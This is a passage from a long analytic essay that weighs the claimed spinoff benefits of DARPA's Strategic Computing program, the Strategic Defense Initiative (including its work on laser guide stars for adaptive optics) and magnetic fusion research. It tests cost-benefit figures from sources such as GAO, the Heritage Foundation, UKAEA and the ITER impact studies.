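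DARPA began funding a prototype in 1981, two years before Strategic Computing. The new program made it possible to build the machine at full size. In 1984 DARPA gave Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, $3 million for a version with 16,384 processors and an option worth $1.65 million to expand it to 65,536. The company also raised $16 million from private investors. It finished both versions ahead of schedule, the larger one by the end of 1985.

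DARPA then became one of Thinking Machines' main customers. Roland and Shiman count about 150 machines sold by 1994, at least 24 of them to DARPA. Gilliam gives a total of 125, of which only a tenth went to commercial buyers. Customers had to learn new programming methods, and even expert users often failed to use the machine to its full capability. The company made small profits in 1989 and 1990, and during that time signed a ten-year lease on luxurious offices for $6 million a year. In 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on DARPA's subsidies for buyers, and the administration of George H. W. Bush, which disliked government picking winners, ended them. The company lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

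Parallel computers existed well before the Connection Machine. The British company ICL was already selling one with 4,096 simple processors when Hillis was designing his. DARPA itself had commissioned ILLIAC IV in 1965. It cost $31 million instead of the planned $8 million, had 64 processors instead of 256, and reached a twentieth of its intended speed. That experience led Squires to insist that each new machine change only one or two things.

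Strategic Computing also paid for rival designs. Carnegie Mellon's Warp passed data along a line of processors and led to a chip that the university developed with Intel. Another DARPA project at Intel linked hundreds of the company's powerful standard processors. In May 1991 one of these machines broke a speed record that the Connection Machine had set two months earlier, and Intel sold a later version under the name Paragon. This approach lasted longer because standard processors had the same cost advantage here as over Japan's inference machines.

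The Lisp machines DARPA bought showed the same weakness of specialized hardware. They ran Lisp, the programming language most popular with AI researchers, and cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. DARPA bought about a hundred for its contractors, but by early 1986 most of those contractors preferred ordinary workstations, which had become fast enough and were much cheaper.

John Hennessy, a leading computer designer at Stanford, credited Squires with showing others that parallel machines were the way past the limits of single processors. Hennessy's opinion carries weight, although DARPA had also supported his research. Squires probably did persuade the makers of scientific computers to change course some years sooner. The effect on today's AI is more doubtful. AI companies train their models on graphics processors, which also apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, but Gilliam points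 out that Nvidia paid for their development by selling them to video game players. The games market would have existed without DARPA.

DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative to build intelligent machines, but the program produced fast computers that few people could use well. In 1993 GAO, the congressional auditor, reported that DARPA had overemphasized hardware while the software for these computers was still primitive.

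### MOSIS

The chip-making service MOSIS may be the most useful achievement credited to Strategic Computing, but it was already running when the program began. MOSIS combined designs from many customers on one silicon wafer so that they could share the cost of a factory run. In the late 1980s, a run for experimental chips cost $50,000 to $60,000, far too much for a student project.

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto made this practical by writing simple design rules that worked with different factories. In 1978 Conway taught a course at MIT and sent the students' designs to California over the ARPANET, DARPA's computer network. Within two years, 250 designers at 15 institutions took part in a single round. Xerox did not want to keep running the service, so Kahn arranged for a University of Southern California institute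 to take over, and MOSIS formally opened in January 1981. By 1988 a designer could buy a small chip for $258 and receive it in about two months.

In its early years, James Clark of Stanford used the service to develop a graphics chip that became the basis of Silicon Graphics. David Patterson's group at Berkeley and John Hennessy's at Stanford used it to test processors with simplified instructions. Sun Microsystems built computers around the Berkeley design, and Hennessy co-founded a company to sell the Stanford one. Most of this work began before Strategic Computing existed, so the program does not deserve credit for it.

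Strategic Computing helped pay for the growth of MOSIS, which handled 258 projects in 1981, 1,790 in 1985 and 1,880 in 1989. By May 1987 DARPA had committed about $89 million to the university institute for MOSIS and other work, and about half seems to have come from Strategic Computing. Kahn had started the service with ordinary funds and would surely have tried to keep it going with them, but the new program made the service easier to sustain. Critics inside DARPA thought an agency for risky research should not run a routine service, and the 1983 plan gave Kahn an argument for keeping it.

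There is good evidence that no one would have provided the MOSIS service without the government. A private firm that tried to sell a similar service had closed by 1984. In 1986 Paul Losleben, who had once managed MOSIS for DARPA, studied whether a company could take it over. University research and teaching made up 89% of its use, and commercial customers only 1.5%. Losleben concluded that investors would probably not take the risk. DARPA kept paying for the service, which outlasted Strategic Computing.

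### Speech recognition

Speech recognition came closest to meeting the 1983 plan's targets. DARPA had supported a large speech program in the early 1970s, then cut it off because its then director thought progress was too slow. Some research continued, mainly using the hidden Markov model, a statistical method that calculates which sequence of words most probably produced a given series of sounds. Such a system can also use the statistics of word order, choosing "turn right" over "turn write" because the first phrase appeared more often in its training data.

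Strategic Computing restored funding for speech recognition research. For the Navy's system alone, eight contractors worked on nine speech projects, and Carnegie Mellon combined the results. In 1987 the university had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy. The plan's target was to recognize 10,000 words in continuous speech from any speaker, and Roland and Shiman report that such systems were running by the end of the program.

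DARPA also changed how researchers measured progress. From 1987 its speech contractors trained their systems on the same set of recordings, many of them questions about naval ships, and tested them on a second shared set they had not heard before. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, scored the results. Previously, each group had usually chosen its own vocabulary and speakers, so readers could not tell whether 95% accuracy reflected a good system or an easy test. With shared tests, researchers could easily see which methods worked and quickly copy them.

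DARPA used shared tests in its later speech programs, and researchers in machine translation and computer vision adopted the approach. Shared testing may have been the program's most valuable byproduct, and it was inexpensive. As with NASA's measurements of nitinol, though, it is impossible to say how much later progress depended on it.

Commercial speech recognition also had sources outside Strategic Computing. IBM developed statistical speech recognition from the 1970s with its own money, and by the mid-1980s had a system that could take dictation from a vocabulary of thousands of words if the speaker paused between them. James Baker, who had built an early statistical system at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded Dragon Systems in 1982, a year before the initiative began. Dragon later sold one of the best-known dictation programs. Strategic Computing probably brought continuous speech recognition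 forward by a few years at most.

### DART and the Gulf War

The boldest claim about DARPA's AI spending concerns the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped American military planners schedule the transport of troops and supplies during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. Roland and Shiman mention a claim that DART contributed enough to the war to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report DARPA's broader statement that DART had more than repaid the agency's thirty-year investment in AI.

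Neither book names the official behind the claim or says what the official counted, and DARPA does not seem to have published a calculation. Without one, nobody can check whether the benefit was money saved on ships and aircraft, planners' time, or the military value of having troops in place sooner.

DART could have repaid Strategic Computing's spending on AI. The Pentagon estimated that the Gulf War cost about $61 billion. If AI accounted for a third of the program's budget, DART would have repaid that share by saving a little over half of one percent of the war's cost. But planners who finish a schedule in hours instead of days may still send the same number of ships, so faster planning doesn't necessarily save money. To show that DART saved enough, an analyst would have to estimate what the same deployment would have cost with the military's older planning tools.

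Roland and Shiman list DART among the applications that DARPA added after the 1983 plan, which had three other demonstrations. DART also drew on automated planning research that DARPA had funded since the 1960s, so the thirty-year version of the claim measures cost more fairly, but it requires a much larger benefit to be true.

Better military planning was one of Strategic Computing's goals from the beginning, so DART is closer to an application than to a spinoff. If DART did repay the investment, that would show that part of the program achieved its goal, but it would be weak evidence about the value of byproducts from a program that fails.

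### Two judgments of the program

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its parts never connected. They call it "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base", and doubt that any plan could have scheduled the inventions the program required. Yet they think it probably spent its money as well as any government research program, and better than most. They offer no figures for this comparison, so it is best read as the informed opinion of two historians.

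The Good Science Project essay is more positive about the failures, and suggests that the land vehicle may have advanced the underlying technology more than the other two demonstrations combined, because it forced vision researchers to test their ideas outdoors and exposed what did not work. This is plausible, but the NavLabs did the same job for less money. The first two NavLabs cost $1.2 million, while the first phase of the Martin Marietta project cost more than $13 million. Carnegie Mellon's researchers also had time to learn from their mistakes, since they did not have to prepare for a public demonstration every few months.

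The essay makes a better case for DARPA's willingness to change its mind. The agency dropped Martin Marietta's vehicle after about three years but kept funding the university's vehicle. If it had judged the vision research only by the original target, it would have stopped funding both.

Neither account has much evidence about the people the program trained. Roland and Shiman interviewed Conrad Bock, a young programmer at IntelliCorp who considered the work equal to a doctoral education. Carnegie Mellon's robot drivers are another encouraging case. But nobody seems to have tracked the careers of the program's researchers as a group, or compared them with those of similar researchers it did not fund.

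DARPA made such a study harder by letting the name Strategic Computing fade from use and moving on to high performance computing while the old budget line was still receiving money. Congress never asked for a formal review of the program, though Roland and Shiman argue that it should require one whenever it funds research on this scale.

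## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began in the same year as Strategic Computing and cost about thirty times as much. Unlike Strategic Computing, it had an office for finding other uses for its research. In a speech on March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Officials soon described the aim more cautiously. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), the research was meant to find out whether and how advanced defensive technologies could help. A negative answer would have been a success by that standard, but Congress would probably not have spent tens of billions of dollars to get one.

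The program spent $30.4 billion through fiscal year 1993, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). About $7.9 billion went to sensors, $7.4 billion to interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, and $5.2 billion to lasers and particle beams. The Pentagon had worked on missile defense since the 1940s and on beam weapons since about 1958, and SDI absorbed several existing programs. Some of the spending and its results would therefore have occurred without Reagan's speech.

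In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the goal from deterring a massive Soviet attack to stopping a limited one. In May 1993 the Clinton administration announced the end of the "Star Wars era" and renamed the program's agency the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. It also cut back Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small interceptors in orbit. After ten years, the United States had no weapons in space and no working defense against long-range missiles.

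### The trillion-dollar forecast

In March 1988, the Heritage Foundation's *SDI's Trillion Dollar Dividend* reported that private companies would sell between $5 trillion and $20 trillion worth of SDI spinoffs. Heritage, a conservative research institute, attributed the forecast to a market research firm, Business Communications Company, but its footnote cites a 1986 issue of the *New York Times Magazine* rather than a study by the firm. Heritage did not specify the products, the years covered or the method, and nobody seems to have published the calculation.

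Even the lower forecast, $5 trillion in sales, was about equal to the output of the whole American economy in 1988. Spread over twenty years, it would have required sales of $250 billion a year, or about 5% of that output. Heritage called the forecast realistic because of what Apollo had achieved, but it valued Apollo's spinoffs at $600 million to $700 million a year. At that rate, it would take more than 7,000 years to reach $5 trillion.

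No later count comes close to the forecast. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization's *1994 Technology Applications Report* (1995) claims roughly 170 products on the market, at least 200 patents and 28 new companies or subsidiaries, but its summary of these results gives no sales figure. The products would have needed average sales of about $29 billion each to reach the lower forecast of $5 trillion. At $100 million each, a generous figure for items such as x-ray windows and chip-cooling software, total sales would have been $17 billion, or about a third of one percent of that forecast.

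The Heritage Foundation urged the administration to use the "spinoff argument" more vigorously. In December 1988 the Defense Department responded to a critical study by saying it had never tried to justify SDI by promising substantial commercial applications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Advances From 'Star Wars' Unlikely, Study Finds* (1988). That may be true of its formal case for the program. But eight months earlier the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which managed the program, had sent Congress its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), which has a fourteen-page appendix on spinoffs.

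### What the Office of Technology Applications counted

SDI's managers set up the Office of Technology Applications in 1986. The office published a newsletter and arranged for outside experts to advise inventors on finding a market. Its main tool was a database for companies, with short descriptions of what the program had developed and whom to contact. The database listed technologies whether or not they had a buyer, and it grew from over 300 entries in 1988 to nearly 2,000 by 1992, according to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Technology Applications Report* (1992).

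The 1988 appendix also lists mostly possible uses. It suggests that laser radar could help entomologists identify insects, and that particle accelerators could deepen the color of gemstones. Nine of its roughly two dozen entries involve the same device, a compact accelerator called a radio-frequency quadrupole. Another entry is the office's own database, which New York State was considering copying.

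The accelerator was a real success, though SDI improved it rather than invented it. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization acknowledged that the idea came from the Soviet Union in 1970 and that Los Alamos National Laboratory first tested a version in 1980. SDI wanted the device for a particle-beam weapon and made it smaller and more reliable. A company called AccSys then supplied one to a hospital in Loma Linda, California, as one component of a machine that treats cancer with protons.

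Counts of finished products are more informative than the database, but they are also flawed. GAO expected 97 products by the end of 1993, and the program's managers claimed about 170 a year or so later. Such a fast rise may reflect better record-keeping or a looser definition as much as new sales. For 170 products to repay $30.4 billion, they would have to be worth an average of about $180 million more than the next best alternative, and it would have to be true that none could have existed without SDI. The program's research on diamond coatings had contributed to three products by 1994, mostly for small markets. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization admitted that the "big payoff", diamond computer chips, had not arrived.

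Some of the products were partly what the government had paid for, so they were not really byproducts. SDI gave research contracts to small businesses and required applicants to discuss the commercial uses of their work. A company that wins money partly because its idea has a market is receiving a business subsidy.

The 1992 applications report says that companies with contracts in at least two different years grew by an average of 48%, and that three SDI contractors made *Inc.* magazine's 1991 list of the 500 fastest-growing private firms. But SDI funded more than 500 small companies, and those that won repeat contracts were probably stronger than the rest to begin with. The Missile Defense Agency, which succeeded the earlier organizations, later reported thousands of research projects over about 25 years, of which only a minority, numbering in the hundreds, led to innovations beyond missile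 defense.

### How an artificial star sharpens an image

SDI's best claim to a scientific spinoff is its part in adaptive optics, which removes the blur that the atmosphere adds to telescope images. Light from a star reaches the top of the atmosphere as flat waves. Pockets of warmer and cooler air then delay some parts of each wave more than others, which makes stars twinkle and blurs their images. In theory, a telescope with a 10-meter mirror can distinguish objects 12 thousandths of an arcsecond apart in visible light (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In practice, the air makes its images at least 50 times less sharp, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992).

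In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed using a sensor to measure the distortion in a bright star's light and a flexible mirror to cancel it. One common type of sensor, the Hartmann sensor, divides the incoming light into many small patches and focuses each patch to a spot. If part of the wave is tilted, its spot moves from where a flat wave would put it, and the direction and distance of the movement show the tilt. A computer combines the tilts into a map of the whole wave.

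The computer then sends electrical signals to small pistons behind the mirror. If one part of the wave lags by a thousandth of a millimeter, the piston at that point pushes the mirror forward by half that distance. This shortens the light's path both to and from the mirror, so the late part catches up. The system has to repeat this process every few thousandths of a second because the air keeps changing.

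The method needs a bright star close to the object being observed, and less than 1% of the sky has a suitable star for full correction in visible light. A laser can create an artificial star, or guide star, anywhere in the sky. The simpler kind uses laser light that air molecules scatter back from a height of 4 to 10 kilometers. Because this artificial star is so near, its light reaches the telescope in a cone and misses some of the air above the mirror's edge. The resulting error roughly triples when the telescope's diameter doubles.

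The other kind of guide star mostly avoids this problem by using a laser tuned to a yellow wavelength that makes sodium atoms glow in a thin layer 90 to 100 kilometers up, far above the turbulence. Neither kind can detect the whole image shifting from side to side, because the air bends the laser beam equally on its way up and down. Astronomers still need a real star for that, but a much fainter one is enough.

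### Nine years of secret research

The table sets the secret American work beside what astronomers were doing in the open.

| Date | Secret work | Open work |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | DARPA pays for research on adaptive optics | |
| 1981 to 1982 | Julius Feinleib proposes the low guide star and William Happer the sodium one; tests begin | |
| 1983 to 1984 | Measurements of both kinds agree with theory | |
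| 1985 | | Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie propose laser guide stars in France |
| 1986 | | European astronomers start developing adaptive optics with real stars |
| 1987 | | Laird Thompson and Chester Gardner begin guide-star research in Illinois |
| August 1988 | A team in Hawaii corrects a star's image using a laser | |
| February 1989 | An Air Force team corrects images continuously | |
| April 1990 | | The European system enters regular use in Chile |
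| May 1991 | The Pentagon releases much of the work | |

*Revolutionary Imaging* (2008), by the Air Force historian Duffner, dates the start of the service's guide-star research to the summer of 1982. In 1983 a team under the physicist Robert Fugate pointed a laser almost exactly at the North Star and measured the distortion in the laser light and the starlight, which agreed closely. By 1989 the team could make images from a 1.5-meter telescope in New Mexico about ten times sharper.

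Fugate announced the results to nearly 400 people at an astronomy meeting in Seattle on May 27, 1991. The screen showed two views side by side, an uncorrected one in which a double star did not show and a corrected one in which it was clear. Duffner reports that the audience fell silent, then began talking all at once.

SDI deserves only part of the credit for this achievement. Researchers had proposed both kinds of guide star before Reagan's speech, and DARPA was already funding the work when SDI began to contribute. SDI's money probably helped most with the expensive experiments of the later 1980s, since its planned ground-based laser weapon needed adaptive optics to keep its beam concentrated through the atmosphere.

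### What astronomers gained and what secrecy cost them

Astronomers learned in 1991 that laser guide stars worked, and gained access to theory and test results that they could not have afforded to produce quickly. They still had to solve a large problem themselves. The biggest telescopes need sodium guide stars, and as of early 1992 nobody had corrected an image with one. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was borrowing a laser from a uranium-enrichment program to try it, but the laser was far too large for an observatory.

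The 10-meter Keck telescope in Hawaii began using a laser guide star in 2004. Andrea Ghez used it to follow stars around the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, and shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for that line of research. Laser guide stars improved the later measurements but were not necessary for the discovery. Reinhard Genzel, who shared the prize for the same discovery, had tracked one of these stars in 2002 with a European system that used no laser.

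Without the military, astronomers would have had the idea by 1985 and started testing it by 1987, though with much less money. A reasonable guess is that the secret research saved them a few years. Suppose sharper images are worth $100 million a year to astronomy, which is generous because one of the largest telescopes cost about that much to build in the 1990s. As with the $100 million invention in the first section, having them three years sooner would be worth about $272 million, or less than 1% of SDI's cost, and having them ten years sooner would be worth about 2.5%.

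Adaptive optics has other uses. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Rochester used it to photograph single cells in the living retina, and fusion laboratories now use deformable mirrors to shape their laser beams. These uses do not need a guide star in the sky, so they owe more to the older work on sensors and mirrors than to SDI.

Secrecy reduced the gain. Happer's proposal came out of a 1982 meeting of Jason, a group of scientists who advise the government on defense, and some who attended regretted that they could not tell astronomers about it. If the Pentagon had published its first measurements in 1984, observatories could have started work seven years earlier. They would not have gained the full seven years, because the telescopes that benefit most had not been built and suitable lasers were lacking. But even a loss of two or three years would be large compared with the total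 gain, which was a few years.

The public also paid for some of the research twice, because Thompson and Gardner unknowingly repeated military experiments. According to the American Institute of Physics, Fugate recalled that avoiding more of this duplication was one reason for the release. The end of the Cold War was another. It also helped that SDI had canceled its ground-based laser, the weapon for which it had wanted adaptive optics, and so had little use left for the technology by the time astronomers got it.

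The same problem affected less dramatic technologies. In 1988 an American company could search the spinoff database only after signing an agreement on sensitive military data and getting the Defense Department's approval. By 1994 the database was open to any American citizen or company. *SDI spinoffs*, an article from the period, named unpredictability and suppression on security grounds as drawbacks of expecting civilian benefits from the program.

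### Medical lasers, sensors, a Moon probe and a rocket

SDI funded medical laser research directly, so the results were not really a spinoff. The research used the free-electron laser, which John Madey of Stanford University had developed in the 1970s. It produces light by sending fast electrons through a row of magnets, and the operator can tune it to many wavelengths. Congress later directed SDI to establish centers where researchers could test such lasers for medicine, and five institutions received them, including Stanford and Vanderbilt University. The National Institutes of Health could have funded the same work without a missile defense program.

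Claims about SDI's medical spinoffs also exceeded the results. The Heritage Foundation wrote that SDI laboratories had discovered a way to cleanse donated blood of HIV. A month later, the SDI program reported to Congress only that a process "is evolving". Hospitals never widely adopted the free-electron laser, which needs a particle accelerator.

Sensors were SDI's largest expense. By 1994 its list of products included a portable infrared camera and purer silicon for infrared detectors. But the Air Force had been watching for missile launches with infrared satellites since 1970, and it would have kept buying better detectors without SDI. The 1988 appendix also suggested that missile-tracking technology could follow a patient's eye during laser surgery. Surgical lasers now track the eye, but a suggestion in 1988 is weak evidence that SDI was responsible.

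The Clementine probe is a better case. In 1994 it tested two dozen of the program's technologies in space and mapped the Moon. A software fault then used up fuel and prevented a planned visit to an asteroid. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization says the mission cost $75 million and took less than two years to prepare. It cost so little partly because the program had already paid to develop the technologies on board. NASA's own small Moon mission of 1998, Lunar Prospector, cost about $63 million. It carried different instruments, but its price suggests that NASA could have bought a mission like Clementine for tens of millions of dollars, so the scientific byproduct was probably worth about that much.

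The DC-X was an experimental rocket that took off and landed upright. SDI wanted a cheap, reusable vehicle that could reach orbit with a single stage. The DC-X was a small first step toward that and never flew higher than about three kilometers. NASA later took over the rocket, which tipped over and burned in July 1996 after a landing leg failed to extend. Blue Origin and SpaceX both landed rockets upright after flights to space in 2015. Several DC-X engineers had joined Blue Origin, so some of what they learned probably carried over. It is much harder to argue that two well-funded companies would have taken noticeably longer without the DC-X.

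### Military uses and the Soviet collapse

SDI's most valuable products may be defenses against shorter-range missiles. In 1993 GAO described plans to spend $2.6 billion on an improved Patriot system and $9.5 billion on a longer-range system, now called THAAD. An interceptor from SDI's research became the PAC-3 Patriot missile, which Ukraine has used against Russian ballistic missiles. SDI had worked on defending allies against short-range missiles since the 1980s, so these systems, like DART, are applications more than spinoffs.

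Uses in other kinds of warfare come closer to being spinoffs, but forecasts of them were also too optimistic. Heritage expected the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, to help the Army destroy Soviet tanks. The Navy later spent about fifteen years developing a rail gun for ships and stopped in 2021 without deploying it.

Some supporters credit SDI with hastening the collapse of the Soviet Union. The optics researcher Robert Tyson argues in SPIE's *Did adaptive optics end the Cold War?* that working guide stars had strengthened Reagan's negotiating position by 1987, and that Mikhail Gorbachev, short of money, gave way. The dates do not fit well, because the first correction of an image with a laser guide star came in August 1988 and was secret. The American Institute of Physics also reported in January 1987 that few of SDI's supporters or opponents expected it to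 outlast Reagan's presidency in its existing form, so Soviet leaders had some reason to wait. Any contribution to the Soviet collapse would be a strategic effect, not a spinoff. SDI's managers listed pressure on Moscow to negotiate among the program's purposes, and the threat of a shield could have had this effect without producing any technology with other uses.

### Scientists drawn away from civilian work

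The Council on Economic Priorities, a New York research group that was usually critical of SDI, argued that the program would harm civilian technology. Rosy Nimroody, who directed its 1987 study, pointed out that SDI employed scientists and engineers who might otherwise have worked on commercial products. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ May Harm Economy, Research Group Says* (1987) quotes her warning that SDI could become the country's "de facto industrial policy". In a second study a year later, the council concluded that any spinoffs were unlikely to be large relative to the program's cost.

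The council overstated SDI's size. It reported that the Pentagon's share of federal research spending had risen from 50% in 1980 to 73% in 1987, and attributed the rise mainly to SDI. But SDI received less than $4 billion of the roughly $55 billion a year the government was spending on research and development. Without SDI, the Pentagon's share would still have been about 71%. The council also complained that California paid 11.8% of federal income tax and won 42.6% of the main SDI contracts. Taxpayers in states that received less could fairly object, but moving money between states does not by itself make the country poorer.

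Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, SDI's director, replied that the program used only 0.25% of the federal budget. This didn't address the concern about scientists, because specialists in lasers or computing were much scarcer than money. The Pentagon already funded more than 80% of federal research in electrical engineering.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people SDI diverted, or what they would have done instead. But even a small diversion could have mattered. If a tenth of the $30.4 billion paid for work by people who would otherwise have done civilian research, and each dollar of that research would have brought outsiders 50 cents in benefits, the country lost about $1.5 billion in spillovers. To make up for that alone, the 170 products would have needed to bring an average net benefit of about $9 million each.

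## Magnetic fusion research, 1950s to 2026

SDI ended after ten years, but fusion research has continued since the 1950s, and its sponsors still expect it to succeed. They defend it by claiming that it will one day supply electricity and that its spinoffs have already repaid its cost. They have relied more on the second claim as the expected date for fusion electricity has been pushed later.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, and it would lose its heat at once if it touched a solid wall. Magnetic confinement works because charged particles spiral along magnetic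 field lines. A field bent into a ring has no ends where particles can escape, but it is stronger on the inside of the bend, which makes them drift out. The tokamak, a Soviet design, corrects this by driving a current through the plasma, which twists the field lines so the drifts mostly cancel. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus, which stays in the field and helps keep the plasma hot, and a neutron, which flies out. In a power station, the neutrons would heat the surrounding wall to make steam.

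### Seventy years of missed dates

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, then the world's largest fusion machine, had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma, but they withdrew the claim within months.

Later forecasts came from institutions with plans and budgets. *The impact of the UK's public investments in UKAEA fusion research* (Herr, Duke et al., 2020), a study for the British government, forecast net energy in 2035 from ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, and electricity in 2050 from ITER's successor.

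| Year of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Controlled fusion within two decades (Bhabha) | Not achieved by 1975 |
| 1980 | A demonstration power plant by about 2000 (US Congress) | Never built |
| 2006 | First plasma in ITER in 2016 | Now planned for 2034 |
| 2018 | SPARC, a private tokamak, running by 2025 | Not yet running in August 2026 |
| 2020 | Net energy from ITER in 2035 | Deuterium-tritium operation now planned for 2039 |

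These dates slipped for different reasons. Early researchers did not know how quickly a turbulent plasma loses heat. The 1980 plan assumed large budget increases that Congress never provided, so the missed date is little evidence of whether the engineers could have met it with that funding. ITER's managers adopted the 2034 and 2039 dates in 2024, after manufacturing defects and other delays, though the machine should be more complete when it starts in 2034 than it would have been at startup under the earlier plans.

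### Where fusion stood in late 2026

Researchers measure progress by the ratio of the fusion power a plasma produces to the heating power it receives. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England produced 16 megawatts from 24 megawatts of heating in 1997, a ratio of 0.67, and closed in 2023 without reaching 1. ITER's target is 500 megawatts from 50, a ratio of 10.

A power station needs a ratio well above 1. ITER will not generate electricity, but if a plant captured about 550 megawatts of heat from a similar plasma and turned 35% of it into electricity, it would generate about 190 megawatts. Heating systems that were 40% efficient would use 125 megawatts of that, leaving less than 70 to run the magnets, refrigerators and pumps before any could be sold.

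ITER's assembly has recently gone well, though the time gained is small compared with the project's 18-year delay. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they lowered the seventh into place on November 25 and 26, and that the last two should follow by mid-2027.

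Private companies promise to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), the American company building SPARC, has raised $4 billion, including $1 billion in July 2026. The company's blog post *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) says that only one machine has so far produced more fusion energy than its fuel received, and that SPARC will be next. That machine, the National Ignition Facility, uses lasers instead of magnetic confinement. The company hopes to open a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s, according to the trade association FIA (2025).

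*Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), an article reposted by nuclear-news, reports that investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion companies in the first eight months of 2026, but that no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes. After seventy years, fusion has therefore supplied no power to any grid, and any value from the research so far has come from knowledge, trained people and byproducts.

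### How £1 became £4

Herr and colleagues at the consultancy London Economics studied the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham. UKAEA announced the result in *Government investment in fusion energy boosts British economy by £1.4 billion*, describing the £1.4 billion as a "direct gain" from £346.7 million of government funding over ten years, or about £4 for every £1. It also credited the program with about 36,900 job-years, each of which is one job for one year.

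The £1.4 billion is gross value added, which is the value of what people and firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy to produce it. The table shows the higher version of the estimate, which UKAEA used.

| Component | Value added | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending by UKAEA's staff | £413 million | £331 million of spending |
| Contracts in UKAEA's records | £198 million | £164 million of purchases |
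| UKAEA's other purchases | £390 million | £255 million of purchases |
| ITER contracts won by British firms | £364 million | About £291 million of contracts |
| "Spin-offs" from ITER | £43 million | A fixed share of the line above |

All but the last line are input-output estimates. For staff spending, Herr and colleagues took pay after tax and savings and multiplied it by 2.27 to account for further rounds of spending by shops and their suppliers. They then multiplied the result by 0.55, the share of sales that is value added. This method adds the effect of Culham physicists' household spending to the £1.4 billion, but not the value of their discoveries.

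The line for spin-offs looks like an exception. It comes from a 2018 study of ITER by the consultancy Trinomics, in which 35% of the ITER suppliers surveyed said they had developed cutting-edge technologies. Trinomics therefore assumed that spin-offs produced 35% of the extra value added in the industries ITER paid directly, and half that share in their suppliers' industries. It also assumed that firms would invest part of this money at 50% above the usual rate, and fed the investment into an economic model. Herr and colleagues divided Trinomics' total for ITER by its figure for spin-offs, got a ratio of 8.53, and applied that ratio to Britain. The resulting estimate isn't based on the value of any actual product, and it would have doubled if British firms had won twice as many contracts, even if the extra work was pouring concrete.

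None of the £1.4 billion therefore measures new technology, which is consistent with UKAEA's announcement describing knowledge spillovers as additional to the benefits in the study. But the sum is not a direct gain, because much of it comes from later rounds of spending.

The ratio of 4 depends on counting only the British government's £346.7 million as the cost. The spending in the table adds up to about £1,040 million, three times as much, because the European Commission paid for much of UKAEA's work and ITER's sponsors paid for the ITER contracts. Each £1 of that spending produces about £1.31 of value added. Multiplying 1.31 by 3 gives a ratio of about 3.9, and the spin-offs raise it to about 4.1.

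Herr and colleagues defend leaving out the European money by pointing out that Britain would have paid the same into the European Union's budget anyway. That is reasonable for measuring what British taxpayers gained. But leaving the money out means that most of the ratio reflects Britain's success in attracting other Europeans' money, which is not evidence of whether fusion research pays.

The study is more cautious than the announcement. It acknowledges that most of UKAEA's skilled staff would have found other jobs in Britain and spent their wages there. If only 10% of the total was additional, each £1 of government money brought in 40 pence. The program breaks even at around 30%, but Herr and colleagues do not claim to know the true figure. The job-years need the same adjustment, since 10,516 of them were worked by UKAEA's own staff.

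UKAEA's *Our impact* gives a newer estimate of £4.3 billion of value added since 2009, against £2.6 billion of government funding. The ratio has fallen from 4 to less than 1.7, for reasons that would not have affected a measure of what the research discovered. The new estimate leaves out the effects of workers spending their wages, because the government's statisticians no longer publish the multipliers for them. Its two components are UKAEA's own staff and supply-chain spending, without a separate line for ITER contracts. Britain's government probably also had to pay a larger share because the country left the European research program.

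### The European studies of ITER

Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's share of ITER, has also paid for studies of its economic impact. Consultants completed the newest in November 2025. Trinomics, which worked on it, says the results are helping the agency and the European Commission in negotiations over the next European budget. Even so, the study is more informative than the British one because it compares ITER with other uses of the money.

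CSIL's *Fusion for Energy Impact on Europe’s Economy and Industrial Competitiveness* (2026) covers spending of €5.62 billion from 2018 to 2024. It uses a model of the European economy to estimate what would have happened without that spending, under three assumptions about where the money would have gone instead.

| If governments had not spent the money on fusion | Extra value added from fusion | Extra job-years from fusion |
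|---|---|---|
| They save it, and nobody spends it | €5.95 billion | 39,000 |
| They cut taxes | €3.95 billion | 16,800 |
| They spend it on general investment across the economy | €0.37 billion | 5,500 |

In its announcement, *Europe’s economy benefits from F4E activities according to new study*, Fusion for Energy chose the first row, claiming "close to 6 billion EUR of added value". But governments rarely cancel a program and leave the money idle. The third row is the relevant one for choosing between ITER and other public investment, and it shows an advantage for ITER of less than 7 cents per euro.

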